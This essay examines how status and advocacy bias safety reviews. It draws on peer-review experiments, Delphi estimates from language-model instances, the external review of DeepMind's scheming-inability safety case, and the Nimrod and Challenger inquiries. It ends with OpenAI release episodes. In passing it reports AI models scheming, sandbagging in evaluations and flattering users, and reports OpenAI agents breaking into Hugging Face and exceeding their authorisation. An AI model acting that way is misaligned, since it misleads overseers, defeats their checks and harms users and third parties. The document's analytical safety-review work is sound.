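Reviewers who learn each other's opinions tend to move towards them, even when they gain nothing by agreeing. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues (2019) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Do experts listen to other experts?*. According to the later version of the paper, *Social Influence among Experts*, they recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals online. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

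Each reviewer scored a proposal from 1 to 8. The screen then showed a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented this range and always set it entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. The reviewer could then change their score.

After seeing invented scores, reviewers changed their own in 47% of these reviews. All but one of the changes were toward the invented scores, and most were by a single point. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none changed them. The reviewers who saw invented scores had seen no arguments, so they were responding only to the scores.

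The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the others, after the analysis adjusted for factors such as professional rank and self-reported confidence. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that this would help any candidate whom a high-status reviewer champions, because the rest of the group would move towards that reviewer's score more than the reviewer would move towards theirs. A presenter with no particular standing could therefore benefit from having a senior ally on the panel.

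Reviewers also raised very low scores only 24% of the time, whereas they lowered very high scores 64% of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues worry that this penalises risky research. In a safety review it could be an advantage, since reviewers would be more likely to maintain strong objections than strong enthusiasm. But these reviewers were anonymous, and someone who has to defend a low score in front of a vice president has more reason to raise it.

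The experiment can't show whether it was a mistake to change a score. Other people's opinions are evidence, and on a standard model of decision-making, a reviewer who wanted only to be accurate would nearly always adjust towards them. But the opinions in this experiment were random, so following them could not have helped. A company gets the most from its reviewers if they form their opinions separately and share them afterwards, because each opinion then adds information.

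Discussion can make a panel agree without making its verdict more reliable. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier and colleagues (2017) had four panels of experienced NIH reviewers discuss and score the same pool of grant applications. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the panels agreed less with other panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides about the research, Carnes and Pier (2017) report agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers, 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An AI company usually has only one release panel, and a unanimous verdict after that panel meets is poor evidence that a second panel would have reached the same one.

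The way NIH panels score applications may contribute to this. Usually three members study an application in detail and announce their scores to the rest. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) report in *Laughter and the Chair* that the other members anchor their scores to the ones they have just heard. A release panel could easily do the same if the head of safety spoke first.

Discussion doesn't always change much. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that experts in a large European grant programme, usually working in groups of three, already agreed closely before they met. Writing reviews before discussion should matter more when reviewers disagree at first, which seems likely when a model has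 new abilities that nobody knows how to test well.

Written review before the meeting also preserves an objection that only one person has. Suppose that six reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If they all write down what they notice before they meet, the chance that at least one of them records the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If they meet first, the chief scientist praises the case, and anyone who has noticed the flaw keeps quiet half the time, the chance that the panel hears about it falls to 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%. The company then has to keep the objections as a list, because averaging the six scores would let five satisfied reviewers outweigh the one who found the flaw.

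Of the four practices, independent writing probably reduces the influence of rank in a meeting the most. It works less well if reviewers expect the presenter to read their signed comments, and it doesn't stop a reviewer from being lenient from the start because of who wrote the case.

### Estimates in rounds

The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other without meeting. They give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, usually without knowing who gave which answer. Barrett and colleagues adapted the method to estimate the probability that a claim in a safety case is true or that a defeater holds up. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini instead of human experts and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

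1. Each instance receives a description of the question and gives a probability between 0% and 100%.
2. A program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, every instance receives a summary of the round, including the individual answers, and gives a new estimate. There are at most five rounds.
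4. The program calculates a weighted average, giving more weight to instances whose answers varied less from round to round.

Barrett and colleagues first tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. People had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the outcomes had since become known. The procedure was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Its forecasts also seemed wrong more often when the instances disagreed, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

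A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about individual questions. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but no help in telling which ones would happen. The procedure gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters did, which may partly explain its advantage.

The second test used eight defeaters from a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The procedure gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 66% for the concern that evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. The estimates varied little over ten runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

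Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as a strength, but nobody knows the right answers for these defeaters. Fifty instances of one model share its training and probably most of its blind spots, so they could agree closely and still be wrong. The team suggests that mixing human experts with language models would improve the method, and anyone repeating the work now would presumably use a stronger model.

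A company that tries Delphi with human reviewers should leave out the weighting in the last step. The weighting gives the most influence to the people who change their minds least, and in the medical school experiment those people were disproportionately the most eminent. The final calculation could therefore restore the influence of rank, even though the procedure hid everyone's rank during the rounds.

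### An assigned opponent

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with having a person who really disagreed, and measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that people produced. People either did not know the devil's advocate's own opinion, or knew that it matched or contradicted the assigned position. Varol (2018), summarising this research, reports that only genuine dissent improved the solutions, and that groups with a devil's advocate did little better at original thinking than groups with no dissenter.

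Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the method of a related experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members but that the researchers had written in advance. One supposed member, person B, argued for high compensation while the majority wanted it low. Some participants believed this was B's true opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both conditions, so only B's perceived sincerity could explain any difference in what participants thought afterwards.

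Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison of real and assigned dissent, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

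These results weaken the case for assigned opposition in a safety review less than they may appear to. The compensation experiment kept the arguments identical to isolate sincerity, but a company appoints a critic mainly to find arguments that nobody has made yet. If the critic finds forty abandoned test runs in the logs, it hardly matters whether the critic's opposition is sincere. Neither experiment measured how many flaws people found in a document.

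The research is more relevant to what happens when the critic reports back. A panel that thinks the critic is only playing a part may find the criticism easy to dismiss, and may even leave more confident in the case. Giving the job to someone who already doubts the case would help, if the company has such a person and they can safely say so. Otherwise, the critic should at least bring evidence that the panel can check.

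### Defeaters and counter-cases

Objections have more force when the rules specify what happens if nobody answers them. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can raise three main types of objection, called defeaters. The reviewer can cite evidence that a claim is false, question the quality of the evidence for it, or accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a company claims that it would take a dangerous model offline within a day, and cites a successful test of its emergency procedure. A reviewer might accept that the test succeeded but have evidence that people would not follow the procedure under real pressure.

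Unless someone refutes the defeater, the reviewers mark the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. An inconclusive investigation leaves the claim unsupported. This limits the influence of the presenter's standing and advocacy, because a presenter who has won over most of the panel still has to answer the one person who objected. Someone must still judge whether an answer is good enough, and under Assurance 2.0 the company can accept a minor doubt as a residual risk if it has explicitly assessed that risk.

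*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied defeaters, counter-cases (full arguments against the safety case) and most of the other practices described above to a real safety case. Its lead editor had also led the work on Delphi, and Bloomfield is one of the creators of Assurance 2.0.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

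In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In the first half, it argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way. In the second half, it used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

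Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then divided up the structured analysis. Some members checked the logic of each step and recorded defeaters, some weighed the test results, and others worked out how a model inside Google could cause serious harm. The team then wrote three counter-cases. Finally, they went back to the doubts from the first reading to see whether the later work had covered them.

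| | First individual reading | Structured analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall view | The case was not complete | The case had important gaps |
| Concerns | Many of the later concerns, once the team combined everyone's notes | The same concerns in more detail, with counterexamples, source checks and counter-cases |
| Covered by only one stage | Four significant points that the structured analysis did not develop | Much of the supporting evidence for the concerns |

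The four neglected points were substantial. The safety case covered whether the model was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and it treated that ability as something a model either has or lacks. It also didn't make clear whether its argument relied on the model being unable to scheme or on humans controlling the model. The fourth point was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

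The structured analysis was better at showing why a doubt was justified. For example, the safety case claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. It labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to human employees. A reviewer who trusted Google DeepMind could easily have accepted the label without checking.

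The reviewers also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss is well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a saboteur with the same access could presumably have done as much damage.

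The two reviewers concluded that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They valued being forced to consider the evidence from different angles, but said that the outputs "were not directly useful".

The first counter-case was that the tests could not justify the claim of inability, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The second was that human oversight of an AI system is weaker than oversight of an employee, since the system works faster and can produce more than people can check. The third was that testing a product is never enough without assurance about the organisation and processes behind it.

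This was thorough work, but it can't establish that structure helped. No second team spent four person-months on the same case without the method, and the structured stage was much longer than the first reading, so it would probably have produced more detail anyway. The first reading also had some structure, since the reviewers had studied the method the week before and worked separately and in writing. They reported that how much each person noticed in that reading clearly depended on their experience with AI, testing and safety assurance. A company might therefore gain more from choosing experienced reviewers than from giving them a better form.

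Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because they advocate the method. Some of the faults they list are departures from the notation they favour. They also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, which is a reasonable way to counter the bias of a developer arguing for its own model. But a team that looks for faults will find some in almost any safety case, so the length of its list doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

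The structured stage apparently did not change the verdict. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. For a company, a quick rejection from several people reading alone could be the most valuable part of the process. The detailed analysis could wait until the presenter had supplied the missing information.

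The review doesn't provide evidence about status bias, because everyone knew whose case it was. The reviewers recommend that the organisation act as the author of its safety cases. That would make individual standing less visible, but it would be hard to combine with OpenAI's plan to hold named managers accountable for their safety cases.

### What a one-sided document can still do

Structured review helps reviewers better assess what the presenter has written, but it can't by itself supply what the presenter left out. Kahneman and colleagues want each rating to depend only on the facts in the relevant chapter. This keeps a good impression of one chapter from influencing the ratings of others, but it also means that a chapter that reports one successful test and omits four failures will earn a good rating.

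Extra reviewers don't solve this problem. In the earlier example of a team that runs five tests and shows one pass, a careful reviewer should raise the probability that the model is safe only from 0.6 to about 0.64. If six reviewers write separately that the model passed the test, the probability should still be about 0.64, because they all read the same selected result. Their agreement confirms only that they read it correctly.

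Vague wording can also survive a structured review. Google DeepMind wrote in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm" but called it "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract, and did not define severe harm. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers did not suggest that this vagueness was deliberate, and they praised the case as unusually explicit among public justifications for releasing a model. But a presenter who wanted approval could leave a term undefined on purpose. Each reviewer would then interpret it differently and approve the claim because it was acceptable on that interpretation, and nobody would notice that they had approved different claims.

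A skilled presenter who knows the form's questions in advance can also tailor the case to them. The team can prepare a fluent answer to each question and spend less effort on problems that the form doesn't mention. The company could hold back a few questions until the team has submitted the case, or let reviewers add their own.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, and decide which parts of the case are weakest, before they read the developer's views on either. This should help reviewers resist advocacy, because they can compare the document with their own list and see what is missing. They also recommend that a developer who must keep evidence confidential state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it.

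All of this takes time that a company under commercial pressure may not want to give. At five major releases a year, a single round of review on the scale of the Google DeepMind exercise would take about 20 person-months. Reviewers who get only a few days will have little chance to do their own analysis and will have to rely mostly on the presenter's document.

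## What accident inquiries found about safety reviews

Accident inquiries give some of the fullest accounts of failed safety reviews, because investigators can read the documents and question the people who approved them. A British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft found that reviewers had approved a safety case without reading it properly. An American inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that managers had overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch.

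### How the Nimrod safety case passed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the aviation lawyer who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later told a nuclear industry conference that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). In the inquiry's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

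The Nimrod's safety case should have caught these flaws. BAE Systems, the contractor, carried out the first two phases, starting in 2001, and the customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

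BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard involving the hot pipe, was in both groups. Many of the open hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed how much it had left open.

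The project team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, then signed off the work without having read any of the reports. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, from Human Factors 101, quotes the Review's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

In the third phase, the project team assessed how serious the outstanding hazards were and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Baber, later said the team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

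Haddon-Cave thought the whole process was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. But a long record of safe flight is evidence only about the aircraft as it was during those flights. For roughly the first twenty years, the Nimrod did not have the permanent mid-air refuelling equipment that Haddon-Cave considered the most likely source of the leaked fuel. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which he wrote should have been a "wake up call".

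### The contractor's standing and what it left out

Nobody read BAE Systems' reports closely, perhaps because it was Britain's largest defence company and its predecessors had built and modified the Nimrod. The reviewers were also careless because they already believed that the aircraft was safe, and because the project team had given the task to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The ministry was going through cuts and reorganisation at the time, and Haddon-Cave wrote in the Review that safety "slipped off the top of the agenda" as savings targets took priority (chapter hosted by UKMAMS OBA).

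The missing information probably mattered more at the handover than BAE Systems' reputation did. Reviewers who already thought the aircraft was safe might well have accepted the same reassuring presentation from an unknown contractor. If BAE Systems had disclosed on its opening slide that 40% of the hazards were still open, the project team would have found it much harder to sign, despite the company's reputation.

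But the omission could mislead the reviewers only if they relied on the presentation instead of the reports, and trust in BAE Systems may have encouraged that. The omission also can't fully explain the later mistake over H73, because by then the project team was classifying hazards itself.

We can only infer whether different rules would have saved the aircraft. Hiding BAE Systems' name would almost certainly have made no difference, since everyone knew who held the contract. Independent written judgements would have been more likely to help if each reviewer had to list the open hazards and give the evidence for closing each one, because someone who hadn't opened the reports would struggle to do that. However, the project team already had a safety management plan that it did not follow, and QinetiQ's approval broke existing regulations. Reviewers could have ignored the new requirements too,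 unless somebody checked their answers.

A fixed standard of proof could have blocked the 2004 handover, such as a rule against acceptance while any potentially catastrophic hazard was open. But it might only have delayed approval, because the project team could still have closed hazard H73 by calling it tolerable, as the team eventually did. To save the aircraft, the standard would have had to specify what evidence justified calling a hazard tolerable, and someone outside the team would have had to apply it.

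Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house and rename them "Risk Cases". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists the common faults he identified, including self-fulfilling safety cases, a criticism similar to Leveson's about confirmation bias. The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the MAA, the military aviation regulator that the government created after the Review.

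AI companies already write their safety cases in-house, so the writers know the system better than outsiders would. But a release panel can still leave its thinking to the presenter. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism of the project team when he wrote that it "outsourced its thinking".

### What the Challenger engineers presented

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, with seven people on board. The Rogers Commission (formally the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident) investigated why NASA had launched after engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against it. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the booster contract. The boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them.

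On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast temperature at launch was about 26°F. That evening they sent charts to NASA officials and discussed them in a conference call. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them slower to seal. He compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might not seal at all.

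Boisjoly's main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature on any flight so far. Hot gas had got past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease, over a 110-degree arc in one of them. Somebody on the call objected that a flight at 75°F had also left soot in a joint. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back.

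The dispute over temperature centred on two damaged flights, too few to establish a trend. A table of temperature and damage for every flight, including those with no damage, would have been a better test.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. The engineers argued that nobody should count on the seals to hold at 26°F, because there was no evidence from such a cold launch. They did not claim to know that the seals would fail.

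### How managers reversed the recommendation

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, rejected this reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

About ten engineers and four managers joined the private discussion. The managers considered tests in which O-rings had sealed even after engineers cut large pieces out of them. Thompson sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers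 decided to recommend the launch, and one of them read out the reasons from a notepad.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Rogers Commission that the company had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. On the evening before the Challenger launch, its managers tried instead to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Lund did not notice the change until days later.

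The change in the burden of proof was enough to reverse the decision on the same evidence. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 20% chance of disaster. NASA would stop the launch if it needed strong evidence of safety, but would let it proceed if the engineers had to show that disaster was nearly certain. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that even the accident would not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

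Here, pressure from the reviewers changed the presenter's own recommendation. Lund said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed, and he seems to have deferred to Hardy. Mason said that the remark made little difference to him and probably affected the engineers more than the managers. Either way, Thiokol's presenters had to satisfy their customer, just as an AI safety team may have to satisfy executives who want a release.

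The disagreement also never reached the people who made the final launch decision. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at Marshall, decided not to report it to the next level. His deputy had understood an earlier call that day as a recommendation to delay and advised telling the programme manager, but Reinartz thought the call had only raised questions that needed answers. The Commission concluded that NASA would very probably not have launched if the final decision-makers had known all the facts.

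### Gradual acceptance of damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan put less weight on that evening. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a process called the normalisation of deviance. When a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided that it was within a safe margin and flew again. Each decision became the starting point for the next, until damage that the design was never supposed to allow seemed normal to them. On this account, the managers sincerely thought that the risk was acceptable and were not knowingly endangering the crew to keep to a schedule.

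Evidence in the Presidential Commission's own report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident gives this account considerable support. In its chapter on the joint's history, the Commission described how NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally accepted it as a flight risk. After damage to a second O-ring in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger. Two of the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and several inches of readiness paperwork did not mention the O-ring problem.

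A run of successful flights made the damage look more acceptable than it was. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th launch. If a faulty seal had a 4% chance of destroying the shuttle on each launch, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 38%. The earlier launches were also all much warmer than 26°F. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, applied the phrase "normalization of deviance" to past fuel leaks on the Nimrod.

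The two explanations differ most over why the warning failed. The Commission emphasised pressure on Thiokol and information that did not reach senior managers. If it was right, passing on the engineers' objections would probably have stopped the launch. Vaughan argued that people who knew about the damage had already learned to see it as acceptable, in which case more communication among them would have helped less.

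Gradual acceptance seems to explain well why Marshall's managers found the warning unreasonable. It explains less convincingly why Thiokol's managers changed their minds in half an hour. Boisjoly had also accepted some damage, and testified that he was comfortable flying within the range of earlier experience, but he still recognised that the cold took the launch outside that range. Lund recognised this too until the burden of proof shifted.

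### Whether other rules would have stopped the launch

Again, we can only infer whether anonymity would have helped. Anonymised charts would probably have changed nothing, because NASA knew they came from Thiokol and was objecting to the evidence rather than to its authors. Hiding the reviewers' names might have helped slightly more, because a written comment from an unnamed reviewer would probably have worried Lund less than hearing a senior customer say he was appalled.

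Independent written judgements could have changed the outcome if they had gone straight to the final decision-makers. Lund and Thiokol's booster manager both opposed the launch before the private discussion, and a record signed then would have preserved their objections. If all the engineers had voted, the result might have been less one-sided than their silence suggests, because Boisjoly acknowledged that some colleagues later said they would have supported launching. Senior NASA officials would have learned of a serious dispute even from a split vote.

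Judging by that evening, a set standard of proof looks like the strongest remedy. A rule against launching below the lowest tested temperature without positive evidence of safety would have kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. According to Vaughan's account, however, Mulloy could waive the existing constraint. He might have waived a temperature limit too, if he had the power to. That power would have had to belong to someone outside the booster project.

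An AI company could write a similar rule for a model whose abilities or form of access go beyond what its tests covered. A critic would only have to show that the tests did not cover the new conditions, and the presenter would then have to show why the old results still apply.

### What inquiries cannot show

The main weakness of accident inquiries as evidence is that they start from a failure. Suppose managers overrule a safety objection before 40 of every 100 launches, and the objections are unrelated to which launches fail. An inquiry into a single accident would still have a 40% chance of finding an overruled objection, and the decision to overrule it would look like the cause. Coincidence is unlikely for Challenger, because the engineers warned about the part that failed. It is harder to rule out for broader findings about culture, paperwork or pressure, because the same problems may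 be just as common in organisations that have had no accident.

Hindsight also makes the important warning easier to pick out. After the fire, H73 looked like the hazard everyone should have noticed, but in 2004 it was one entry in a long list. Haddon-Cave was confident that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. He may have been too confident, since the orthopaedics trial suggests that even careful reviewers can miss serious faults.

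Witnesses also know the outcome, and many have reputations to protect. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final review as a calm and rational discussion, while Boisjoly remembered leaving the room "badly defeated". According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE Systems responded to the Nimrod Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but most of the wreckage had disappeared, and Haddon-Cave himself could only rank the likely sources of the fuel.

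Neither inquiry compared the failed review with a sample of similar reviews that went well. The closest evidence is Lund's testimony that Marshall had never before made Thiokol prove that a booster wasn't ready. A researcher could check this against the records of the 24 earlier launches by recording how often a contractor advised delay, who had to prove what, and whether NASA flew anyway. An AI company could keep similar records for every release review, including the ones that cause no trouble.

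## What is known of release decisions at AI companies

Release decisions at AI companies are harder to reconstruct than the decision to launch Challenger. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, from people who have fallen out with them, and from reporters who talk to both. The best-documented episodes at OpenAI include a release that went wrong, a release that the company stopped, and two disputes about what happened inside the company.

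### Good test results and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them excessively and insincerely, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, then withdrew the update.

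OpenAI later explained what it had known before the release. Its own tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no specific test for it before deployment. The testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

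The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions (Willison 2025). The favourable results deserved very little weight in judging whether the model was too flattering. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model may do at least as well as a sound one in an A/B test that measures whether users like it.

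Suppose that 80% of updates are sound, meaning they have no serious behaviour problem, and the other 20% are flattering. If 80% of sound updates and 90% of flattering ones do well in A/B tests, a good result should slightly lower the probability that an update is sound, from 0.80 to 0.78. If expert testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 50% of flattering ones, their unease should lower it further, to about 0.42. These percentages are invented, but they show how testers' vague unease can be better evidence of a behaviour problem than an A/B test that precisely measures something else.

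OpenAI blamed gaps in its testing and did not suggest that anyone senior had persuaded the reviewers. But numbers can sway reviewers much as a persuasive presenter can, because a reviewer who has only an impression may feel unable to object to them. Boisjoly faced this when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about the O-rings. Hiding names would not have helped him or OpenAI's testers. A set question about flattery might have helped the testers, since the company already knew about the problem and some of them had noticed that something was wrong.

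Afterwards, OpenAI concluded that it should test models for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research. That should make it harder for reviewers to overlook sycophancy again. It will help less with a problem that nobody has named yet, for which testers' unease may be the only warning. The company could require someone to find out what is bothering the testers before a release goes ahead. On the invented figures, this would delay 18 of every 100 updates, including 8 sound ones, which seems worthwhile if the delay is a few days.

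How much weight the testers' remark deserved depends on how often the same testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### What OpenAI's board heard about safety approvals

A company's board rarely examines a model itself, so it relies on others to report what the reviewers decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts. The allegation is that in winter 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a board member, reportedly learned later that the committee had approved only one.

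In a May 2024 podcast, Toner made the broader accusation that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on multiple occasions (Fortune (2024)). She also said that board members first learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from the announcement on Twitter, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

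Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left, replied in the Economist. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which they said had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman (Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). Their reply addresses whether the board had to remove him in November 2023, but not whether he misdescribed the approvals a year earlier. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Toner had helped to remove Altman, and Taylor and Summers were directors of the company he had returned to run.

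The story about the three enhancements is therefore a second-hand allegation. Even if it is accurate, Altman may have misled the board on purpose, misunderstood what the committee had decided, or counted approvals that he expected to come through. In any of these cases, the board would have been relying on the chief executive's word for the outcome of a review. A chief executive's standing creates this risk, because few directors would think to ask him or her for the committee's minutes.

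The simpler remedy is for the committee to send its decisions directly to the board. Anonymity could not have solved this problem, because a board has to know when its chief executive is speaking. NASA's final decision-makers had no such direct channel to the engineers at Thiokol. If Toner's account of ChatGPT is right, OpenAI's board had no chance to weigh any evidence before the product launched.

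### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's reviews sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, as eWeek reported. Releasing another model that exceeded its instructions so soon afterwards could have done OpenAI serious damage, so the executives who would normally push for a launch had their own reasons to wait.

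The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra also came from test results, unlike the unease about GPT-4o. Outsiders would learn more from seeing how the company handles an ambiguous result in a quiet year, when a competitor has just released something better. Without knowing who presented the case for GPT-6.1 Astra and who opposed it, they can't tell whether anyone's standing affected the decision.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

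The dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang may have affected whether OpenAI's staff are willing to object to a release decision.

OpenAI dismissed the three employees around the start of October 2026. The company said it did so because of how they handled sensitive information, not because of their safety concerns. They dispute this account. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

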